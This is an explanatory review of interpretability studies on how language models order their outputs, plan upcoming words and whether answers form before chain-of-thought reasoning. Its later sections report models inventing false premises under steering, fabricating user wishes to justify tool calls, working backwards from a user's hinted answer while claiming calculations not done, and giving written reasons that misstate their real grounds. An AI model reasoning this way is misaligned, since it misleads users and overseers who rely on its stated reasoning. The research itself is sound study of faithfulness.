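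The same study gives some evidence of how the model uses its layers when it answers directly. After training Llama3-8B on solutions alone, the researchers gave it puzzles followed by a true or false verdict, such as "Oliver is a knight", and trained a probe at each layer to tell true verdicts from false ones. Probe accuracy reached 85% at a later layer when the puzzle had more people, as we would expect if larger puzzles need more stages of computation. But the researchers measured accuracy on the same 400 statements they had used to train the probes. With thousands of numbers per hidden state, a probe can fit 400 examples even when their labels are random. Accuracy was much lower for the model before training, which is better evidence that the training changed something.

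### Writing the easy parts first

A model can use the verdicts it has already written to work out the next one, so the order of the list matters. A model that gives its verdicts along the chain from Ana to Dee needs one comparison for each. If it has to start with Dee, it must work out the whole chain, or count the accusations, before it writes anything. A reply that gives the solution before the explanation has the same problem, and a later section covers the resulting errors.

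Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, measured how the order of filling in cells affects how well a model solves Sudoku. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on 1.8 million puzzles. The model read the given digits and then wrote the missing ones, without writing out any reasoning. It used three tokens for each cell: row, column and digit. The versions differed only in the order of the cells in the training solutions.

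In the fixed order, the solutions ran from the top left of the grid to the bottom right. The model filled 58.64% of the empty cells correctly and solved 7.2% of the puzzles completely. With the cells in random order, it got about 52% of cells and 1% of puzzles right. For the third version, the researchers put the cells in the order a Sudoku-solving program filled them. The program used seven strategies that people commonly use, trying easier ones first. With this order, the model got 94.23% of cells and 87.18% of puzzles right.

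The training solutions contained the same digits in all three versions. In the program's order, each digit follows fairly directly from the ones already on the grid, so the model can more often work it out in a single step. The top left cell of a hard puzzle might depend on a dozen other empty cells, and a model that has to fill it first must account for all of them in one step.

To write in a good order, the model also has to find the next easy cell. Shah and colleagues tested the filling on its own by letting the program choose each cell while the model supplied only the digit. The model trained in the program's order then got 99.02% of cells right, so most of its errors without this help came from attempting cells too early. Being given a good order made little difference to the model trained in random order, which reached 54.57%. That model had been trained to fill cells of every difficulty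 at any moment, and the researchers suspect that the hard cells kept it from learning even the easy strategies.

The 87.18% accuracy came from greedy decoding. Beam search, which keeps only the five most probable partial solutions at each step, raised accuracy to 94.21%. With beam search, an order that ranked slightly lower at one step could still be chosen in the end.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model keeps track of which digits remain possible in each empty cell, as people do with pencil marks. They stopped the model partway through a puzzle, gave it the row and column of an empty cell, and looked at the digits with the highest output scores. They did not train a probe, although the paper's abstract mentions linear probing. If the solving program had three possible digits for that cell, for example, they counted how many of them were among the model's top three. The average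 overlap across all empty cells, including those the model was not about to fill, was 93.19% with 35 cells filled and 99.37% with 75 filled.

This is good evidence that a single step computes a list of candidates for whichever cell the model has to fill. It is weaker evidence of sophisticated reasoning, because a model could get much of the overlap by excluding digits already in the same row, column or box. The test also gave the model the number of candidates, and it covered only puzzles that the model solved.

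Order mattered less for zebra puzzles with three to six houses and as many categories. The model completely solved 91.17% of them after training in a solving program's order and 79.36% after training in a fixed order, but almost none after training in random order. Shah and colleagues attribute the good result for the fixed order to the many small puzzles in the test set. This fits the earlier point about the eight assignments, because one step can work out even an awkward cell if the puzzle is small enough.

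All of these puzzles can be solved step by step without guessing. Island puzzles usually require the solver to make an assumption and later retract it, which can't be written out in a bare list of verdicts. A good order may therefore help less with island puzzles, and written reasoning may help more.

There is also a mathematical argument that order matters. As the previous section explained, left-to-right prediction can reproduce any distribution over texts, but that guarantee doesn't limit how much computation each token needs. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the task of writing a random number followed by its prime factors. A writer who can insert text anywhere can choose the factors, multiply them, and put the product in front. A left-to-right writer has to write the product first. Even if it got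 the product by multiplying two primes it hadn't written down, those primes wouldn't carry over to the next step, so it would have to factor the number to recover them.

Arnon and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises for every one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. They assume that each step is efficient and that the writer produces exactly the required text. The second assumption rules out a chain of thought, in which a model could write down the factors before answering in the required form.

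### Models that fill in blanks in any order

Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right. In the common masked form, the model starts with every position of the answer blank. On each pass it predicts a token for each blank, keeps one or a few of these predictions, and discards the rest. It can fill whichever blank it is most confident about, so it can find an easy-first order without seeing one in its training data.

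*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) describes small models of this type trained on logic puzzles. The standard version solved 80.2% of Sudokus and 96.9% of zebra puzzles when it filled in the blanks it was most confident about first. We can't compare these figures directly with those of Shah and colleagues, because the models and their training differ. But the diffusion models did not need a solving program to arrange their training solutions.

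Being able to fill blanks in any order explains only part of this success. He and colleagues built a second version that could also do this, but its prediction for one blank could not draw on the hidden states at the others. Accuracy fell to 68.1% on Sudoku and 71.5% on zebra puzzles. In the standard version, the hidden states at the blanks seem to hold partial conclusions about unfilled cells, which the model can use without first filling those cells.

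A standard diffusion model takes more computation because it processes the whole sequence again on each pass, including the blanks. To fill 50 cells of an 81-cell grid one at a time, with one token per cell, it would process 50 × 81 = 4,050 tokens. A left-to-right model with a key-value cache would process each token about once. The version without shared predictions could leave out the other blanks, and it needed 54% of the standard version's processing on Sudoku and 52% on zebra puzzles.

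A model can get some of the same benefit while writing from left to right. He and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict several future tokens at once, as well as the next one. This greatly improved their results on the same puzzles, and they often beat diffusion models that filled blanks in random order. Ordinary models' weakness on these tasks therefore comes only partly from the order of writing, and partly from how little they compute about the rest of the answer at each step.

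Diffusion models can put off a difficult cell, but in the standard form they can't change a cell once they have filled it. A model writing a chain of thought can at least add "No, that's wrong" and continue, whereas a bare grid has no space for a correction. Whether the whole solution also takes shape early is a separate question. It should be easier to study in diffusion models than in ordinary ones, because every pass produces a provisional value for each blank, and researchers could count how many of those values remain in the final solution.

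*LatLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a model has to fill a position too soon. The researchers trained a 482-million-parameter model that writes several lines of text at the same time. One test problem is a short series of sums in which the third line has to repeat the result of the second. When every line advanced by one token per round, the third line reached the position for that result three rounds before the result existed. The model wrote 5 instead of 7. The rest of its arithmetic was consistent with the 5, and the final answer was wrong.

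The remedy was to let a line wait. The model measured its uncertainty about each line's next token and held back any line where that uncertainty was above a set threshold, while the others went on. With this rule it solved the same problem. On a full set of such problems it got 96.5% right, compared with 78.5% for an earlier design in which lines could not wait, and it used fewer than half as many rounds as a model writing one token at a time. The wrong 5 came from having to fix a value before the model had worked out what that value depended on, not from writing left to right. A model that must open its reply with a verdict on Ana can be in the same position.

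## How models prepare for words they have not yet written

A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". It writes "an" first, but "an" is right only because "accountant" follows. A later word can therefore determine an earlier one, even when the model writes one token at a time, as long as the model's hidden states already contain information about the later word. In the island puzzle, a verdict on Ana could similarly shape the reasoning written before it. Most of the evidence on looking ahead comes from rhyming verse and short questions, where researchers can predict roughly which word the model will write.

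### Planning forward and backward

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the hidden states at an earlier token encode something about a later word, such as its sound. In backward planning, the model uses those states to choose the words in between. Planning succeeds if the early states help cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. In the example above, it would be forward planning if the hidden state at "is" represented "accountant", and backward planning if the model chose "an" because of that state.

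*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why decoding a future word from a model's hidden state is not enough to show planning. If a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model would have nothing to plan.

To show planning in the strict sense, researchers have to change the model's early state and check that both the later word and the words leading up to it change to match. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already encode "Austin", and deleting that information might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would show that the early state causes the later word, but it wouldn't show planning, because the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was. In a logic puzzle, the later word is the verdict and the words leading up to it are the chain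 of thought.

### Changing the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They trained a separate network to break the model's internal numbers into features, each meant to respond to a single concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

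When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended on words like "habit" much more often, and the rest of the line changed too. Maar and colleagues give the example "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison that had led up to the rabbit. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one example, after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

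The injections show that the model can write towards a word that researchers place in its hidden states. The suppression experiment is better evidence that the model normally writes this way, because it removed something the model had produced by itself. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Maar and colleagues also object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

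### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises, uses a different method to find planned words. If we change a hidden state at layer ℓ slightly, the final-layer states at that token and all later tokens also change slightly. A grid of numbers called a Jacobian gives the size of each of these effects. The researchers averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts and over the positions within them:

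J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the state they change and t′ the position where they measure the effect. To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the weights W_U that the model itself uses to score the next token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that a state like this tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. Because of the averaging, a token scores high only if the state promotes it across many contexts, not just in one unusual prompt.

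The lens also gives each token its own direction, a list with as many numbers as the hidden state. To swap two words, the researchers measure how much of each word's direction a state contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

The researchers argue that these directions form a workspace, a small set of concepts that the model can report and that many of its later computations use. About 25 are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. The lens can miss concepts that take more than one token to write, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

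The researchers tried the lens on a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and finished with "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme, so this is backward planning, though only one word ahead. The researchers made the swap at every token, including the ones just before "morning", so we can't tell how much the model relied on what it had stored at the start of the line.

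### Steering rhymes and answers in open models

To see how common planning is, Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They applied the steering method described in the first section to a single token at the end of the first line, for example to push a model from rhymes with "sick" towards rhymes with "pain". The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one, except for two models that rhymed poorly anyway.

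Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by showing the model only the second line, with its last word removed, and asking it to fill in the gap. For example, if the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", they checked whether it would again choose a word like "trick" without seeing the first line. All the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines, so steering had changed the earlier wording as well as the final word. When steered towards "-ain", one model preferred to end the line about the house with "sun and rain".

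The question-answering test used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". In all 23 models, steering the model from "eye" towards "heart" at the end of the question made it write "an" less often and "a" more often. This shows that planning isn't limited to verse, but the article usually comes just before the noun, so the model doesn't have to plan far ahead.

Much of the rhyming evidence doesn't establish that a model chooses a rhyme before it begins the second line. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but changing the hidden state there is a lot like changing the word. If the state at "wing" starts to resemble the state at "light", every later step that uses it will get a different sound to rhyme with, whether or not the model has already chosen a rhyme. The line break is a better place to test this because it has no sound of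 its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

### Information that most models don't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families encode at the line break with what those models use. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first token of the second line. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

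They then ran interchange interventions. In one, they copied hidden states from a run whose first line ended in "fear" into a run whose first line ended in "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the percentage of second lines that took the new rhyme when the states from all layers were copied at once.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
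|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. At around layer 30, its attention moves the rhyme from the last word to the line break, mostly through five heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer. When Ma and Rui copied the state from a single layer, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of lines. When they replaced only what those five heads had carried over from the last word, it appeared in 57%. These estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%.

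The other models encode the rhyme at the line break but keep attending to the rhyme word itself as they write. The probe therefore finds information at the line break that these models barely use. They could still plan backward by attending to "fright" early in the second line and producing words that lead to a rhyme. Ma and Rui counted only the rhymes and did not check whether the words before them changed.

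Hanna and Ameisen tested the words leading up to the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that signal the approaching end become active, and attention fetches the sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers pushed the larger models towards a new sound, about 40% of the lines rhymed with it, compared with about 60% that rhymed correctly without a push. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme didn't help them reach it. Under the same push, they were just as likely to reach it from the words of their original line.

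This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models. The difference may come from the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the remaining words could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which may have worked equally well with either line. Maar and colleagues' test can also succeed if only the last word or two before the rhyme lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found some of this short-range planning. In a minority of couplets, Qwen3-14B had features for a specific word slightly before writing it, such as "night" during the phrase "in the night". They conclude that even this model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

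Their evidence for planning is stronger in the choice between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. When a model had correctly chosen "an", switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When it had failed to choose "an", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. The features had little effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

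Much of the effect of the "accountant" features on "an" passes through intermediate features, including ones for choosing an article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features might instead promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. They held all the other features fixed, which blocks any indirect effect, and the effect on "an" became much weaker.

A related test shows that a model can have the information it needs to choose the right word and still not use it in time. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the smaller models could work out that one dog remained, but they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Planning improved with size in these experiments, and the largest models in use today have far more than 14 billion parameters, so the results don't set a limit on how far ahead a model can plan.

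How far ahead the information extends also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in sequences generated from a formal grammar, the model's computation before each output mainly carried information about the next few tokens. In path-finding tasks, it also carried a good deal of information about later tokens, which makes sense because the right first move depends on where the path has to end. The measurements don't show whether the model used this information.

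### Stored for later, or left behind by chance?

Hidden states might contain information about later words even if training never taught the model to prepare for them. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations for such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need for the next token, because it is likely to be useful later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and some of that happens to be useful later too.

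In ordinary training, an error at a late token also changes how the model processes earlier tokens. Let ℓ_j be the error in the prediction at position j, and let θ_i be the model's weights as it uses them at position i. The weights are the same at every position, but treating them as separate copies lets us see where each adjustment comes from. Training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

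The terms with j greater than i train the computation at one token to reduce errors at later tokens. Wu and colleagues removed those terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read the hidden states at earlier tokens, but training did not adjust those states to help with later tokens. If the myopic model predicts text much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must help the ordinary model's predictions.

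The researchers first built a task that should require pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers, and its target at each position is either the current number or a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. Calculating each sine when its number arrives is much easier than calculating ten at once, but that sine is useless for the current prediction. Ordinary models learned to calculate the sines in advance even when the sum was the target only 1% of the time, which meant about 90% of the stored values were never needed. Their error in that version was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

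The difference was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model both ways and measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. The ordinary model scored 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context. Breadcrumbs seem to explain most of the forward-looking information in models of this size.

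Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the comparison is less clean than for GPT-2. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, much shorter than a typical chain of thought about a puzzle.

The breadcrumbs explanation covers how information about a later word came to be in the model, so it is compatible with the model using that information to plan. A model needs some information about "accountant" to predict "an", the next token. Training on next-token prediction alone can therefore lead it to represent the noun early, and that representation can still cause the model to write both words.

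### Why a puzzle is harder to plan for than a rhyme

A model can get a rhyme almost directly from what it has stored. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) proposes that language models hold information about how individual tokens sound and have circuits that retrieve it. Given "grab it", a model can look up words with a similar ending and have "rabbit" available before it starts the next line. Finding "accountant" from a description of the job is also mostly recall. But the model has no stored fact about whether Ana is a knight, so it has to work that out from the three statements before it can plan towards the right verdict.

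A model can do some reasoning while producing a single token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one unstated step like this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that matched the swapped-in word 70% of the time.

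Longer derivations used more of the model's layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number at the top of the lens's list changed from 21 to 42 to 49 in successively later layers. This fits the limit on dependent operations described in the previous section.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. On school mathematics problems, this harmed direct answers much more than answers with a chain of thought. They infer that writing out intermediate results reduces how much the model has to hold internally. If a puzzle is too long to solve in one step, the model can't work out the verdict before it starts writing. But it could still start with a guess about Ana, and a wrong guess could shape the reasoning as a planned rhyme shapes a line.

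## Whether the answer is present before the reasoning starts

When a small chat model can answer a question from memory, researchers can often predict its final answer from its hidden states before it writes any reasoning. Shifting those states toward the opposite answer often changes the model's final answer, and the model may then write false statements that support the new one. The evidence is much weaker for logic puzzles, and some experiments have found no sign of the answer before the reasoning starts.

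### Reading the answer at the last token of the prompt

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a set of clues about the order of some objects.

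Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". For 500 questions per task, the researchers saved the hidden state at the colon, let the model reason and answer, and sorted the states by the answer it gave. Their probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ_yes − μ_no, where μ_yes = (1/N_yes) Σ h_i

The sum runs over the N_yes questions that the model answered with yes, and μ_no is the same average for no. To score a new question with hidden state h, they calculated the cosine of the angle between h and w:

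s = (h·w) / (|h| |w|)

A high score predicts that the model will answer yes. They tested the probe on 500 other questions and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random question the model answered yes scores higher than a random one it answered no. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the best layer for each model and task.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sports | Logical deduction |
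|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped the models most. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out their answers to the logic questions while they write.

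The researchers also took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. This was also true for logic. However, the sample contained only questions the model had answered correctly, which are more likely to be ones it could answer without reasoning.

When reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer was inserted, the models changed 18% to 40% of their answers on logic and 52% to 78% on anachronisms. An answer can therefore be almost perfectly readable before the reasoning starts and still change when the text the model reads contradicts it.

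### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes, and a negative α pushes it towards no. The experiment pushed the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly.

A strong push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning so badly that it guesses, which would change about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore also pushed with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w, which changed up to about half of the answers. Pushing along w changed more answers for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models, which the random pushes affected least.

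The researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, check the reasoning behind the changed answers. Sometimes a steered model had made up a fact to support its new answer. For example, one wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then accepted an implausible sentence about him. In a logic question, Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada, and Mel finished above Ada. The steered model reversed the second clue, writing that "Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada came first.

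In other cases the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. One model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

In a random sample of 200 changed answers, the checking model judged that 54% had neither a coherent argument nor correct premises, 24% had a false premise that supported the conclusion, and 20% had true premises that did not support it. Incoherent reasoning was more common on logic than on the other tasks, so steering often damaged the reasoning there rather than simply redirecting it. The labels are approximate, since a second check of the same 200 answers agreed with the first in 81.5% of cases.

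Cox and colleagues consider the possibility that steering changes the answer only by changing the reasoning. They argue that this can't be the full explanation, because the answer sometimes changed while the reasoning stayed correct. But they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering could have directly affected the choice between yes and no, whatever the model had computed at the colon.

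Steering might therefore install an answer that wasn't already there. The researchers concede that their experiment can't settle this, but they point out that they calculated w entirely from states that precede the reasoning, and that the invented premises show steering affects more than the last word. They suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer, but leave that to future work. A stricter test would steer only at the colon.

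The results were weaker in the one reasoning model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and on the other tasks it was considerably lower than in the chat models. Steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that this model relies more on what it writes because its training rewarded useful reasoning.

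### Deciding whether to call a tool

An early decision was easier to find in reasoning models when the choice was simpler. *Therefore I am. I Think* examines Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL, which test whether a model should call an external tool. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted their decisions with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

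The researchers then steered the models on 100 examples for each direction and benchmark. They report that steering changed 7% to 79% of decisions overall, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the percentage that changed at the strongest setting, where the lowest figure is 11%.

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
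| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered the model with a true-versus-false direction taken from a logic benchmark. This changed none of the decisions, so steering by a similar amount in an arbitrary direction was not enough to change them.

When steering pushed models towards a function call, they often wrote justifications for the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play the song. With steering, it noted the same problem but wrote that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so.

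Two other language models judged how the steered responses differed from the unsteered ones. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had switched the model to making a tool call. In 53 of these, the steered model invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Steering the same model away from a call mostly made it deliberate longer and more repetitively, which was the main difference in 18 of the 27 changed decisions on which the judges agreed. A model pushed into an unsuitable call may make things up because the call needs specific settings.

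The experiment has the same weakness as the yes-or-no study, because the researchers steered the model throughout its response. Qwen3-4B also changed its decision more often when it reasoned first. When steered towards making a tool call on When2Call, it changed its decision 62% of the time with reasoning and 29% without. This may be because steering acts over more steps in a longer response.

Choosing whether to call a tool is also very different from solving a logic puzzle, because it mostly depends on whether a listed tool fits the request. A model can check that while it reads the prompt, without a chain of deductions like the one about Ana.

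### Looking for the answer word in the question

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) looked for early answers without training a probe. They asked Gemma-3-4B to think step by step through 400 questions. They then searched for the model's eventual answer word in the hidden states at every token before the reasoning began.

The researchers used the Jacobian lens, described in the previous section, and a simpler tool called the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's own final scoring to the hidden state at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the country with the Sydney Opera House, the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia".

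An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer and any token before the reasoning. For comparison, the researchers counted how often a plausible wrong answer of the same kind ranked first. They used only the 258 questions that the model eventually got right.

| Type of question | Correct out of 100 | Right answer readable, logit lens | Right answer readable, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
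|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: recall one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop: combine two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial: deduce from rules or track a situation | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering: arrange objects using clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

Serial questions resemble logic puzzles because they take several steps, and more than half of their answers were readable early. But that figure combines deductions, where the answer is a truth value, with questions about tracking a changing situation, so it doesn't show how often the answer to a deduction was readable early. A model that guessed a truth value would also often be right. The low rate for wrong answers doesn't rule out guessing, because the researchers discarded every question where the model still gave a wrong guess as its answer after reasoning.

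Ordering puzzles are closer still to zebra puzzles, because the solver has to combine several clues to place the objects. Here the lenses almost never showed the right answer before the reasoning. Wrong answers came first more often, but they had more chances, because each puzzle has several wrong objects and the researchers counted whichever one ranked highest. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the model favored wrong answers.

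Cox and colleagues took their logic questions from the same benchmark as the ordering puzzles, and their probes did better than chance. Their questions asked for a yes-or-no answer about a statement in the prompt, which can take less work than naming the object in a given position. A trained probe can also detect a slight tendency towards yes, while a lens has to rank one particular word above the rest of the vocabulary.

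Zahedi and colleagues did not change the early answers, so their results don't show that the model used those answers. Another experiment in the same study shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a word everywhere the lenses can read it. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the lenses could read "Texas" at both "Dallas" and "is". Swapping Texas for another state at "Dallas" made the model give that state's capital in 92% of 40 cases, but the same swap at "is" worked in at most 8%.

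Han and colleagues also found no early answer in their synthetic deduction task, which they built to remove surface cues. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing. Larger probes trained on the states from before the reasoning fitted up to 96% of their training examples, but none got more than 19.3% of new ones right.

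A probe can miss an answer because it is too weak, so Han and colleagues ran another test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They added an artificial signal for the answer to the hidden states. The probe recovered the answer 88% of the time even when the signal was at a tenth of its full strength. Without the signal, it was right 26.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The probe could therefore detect an answer stored in the form they had added, but the model might store its answers differently. They also read only one layer in each of these tests.

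### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A user can put an answer in the prompt, as in "I think Ana is a knave. Can you check?" The model then has a candidate answer before it reasons, without having worked anything out.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote down for math problems with what it computed internally. When the model had to calculate the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, so it was computing a step that it also wrote down. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

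If the user had hinted at the answer to such a problem, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. Suppose the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user has suggested 4. A model working backwards would divide 4 by 5 and report that the cosine is 0.8. To someone reading the steps in order, this would look like an ordinary calculation.

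The example shows that an answer can shape the reasoning written before it. But the user supplied that answer, so the example doesn't show that models normally find one in advance. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the apparent absence of a cosine calculation is weaker evidence than the backward steps the researchers found.

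A model can also agree with a hint because the hint is right. *Catching rationalization in the act (2026)* therefore calls reasoning motivated only if the model follows the hint and would have answered differently without it. For the island puzzle, we would compare the model's verdict on Ana with and without the user's opinion. One of the paper's tasks is to predict from the hidden states, before the model writes anything, whether its reasoning will be motivated.

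A prompt can influence a model's answer without explicitly suggesting one. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that reordering the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples could sway a model's answer, while the model's written reasoning misrepresented why it chose that answer.

### What an early reading might be picking up

Probes can pick up surface cues, like the opening accusation in the first section's example. Cox and colleagues ruled out one such cue, the option letter, by randomising whether "yes" was option A or B. But the researchers don't claim that w stands for "my answer is yes". When they decoded w into words for the anachronism task, they sometimes found concepts such as "impossible". The difference between a cue and an answer hardly matters in that task, because noticing that an iPhone at Iwo Jima is impossible amounts to answering the question.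 It matters more in a puzzle, where noticing an accusation does not settle who is lying.

This objection applies more strongly to the tool-calling results. Some prompts in When2Call list no tools, and a probe could predict the decision for those by detecting the empty list. In the other benchmark, the examples that call for a tool and those that do not come from different collections, which may differ in style. The control with the unrelated direction showed that the steering effect was specific, but it did not test what information the probe used.

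Question difficulty is another possible confound, especially for probes that predict whether the model will be right. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained such probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B after four tokens of reasoning about mathematics problems, and they reached an AUC of 0.84. But half the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. A probe that could only tell easy problems from hard ones would therefore score about 0.77.

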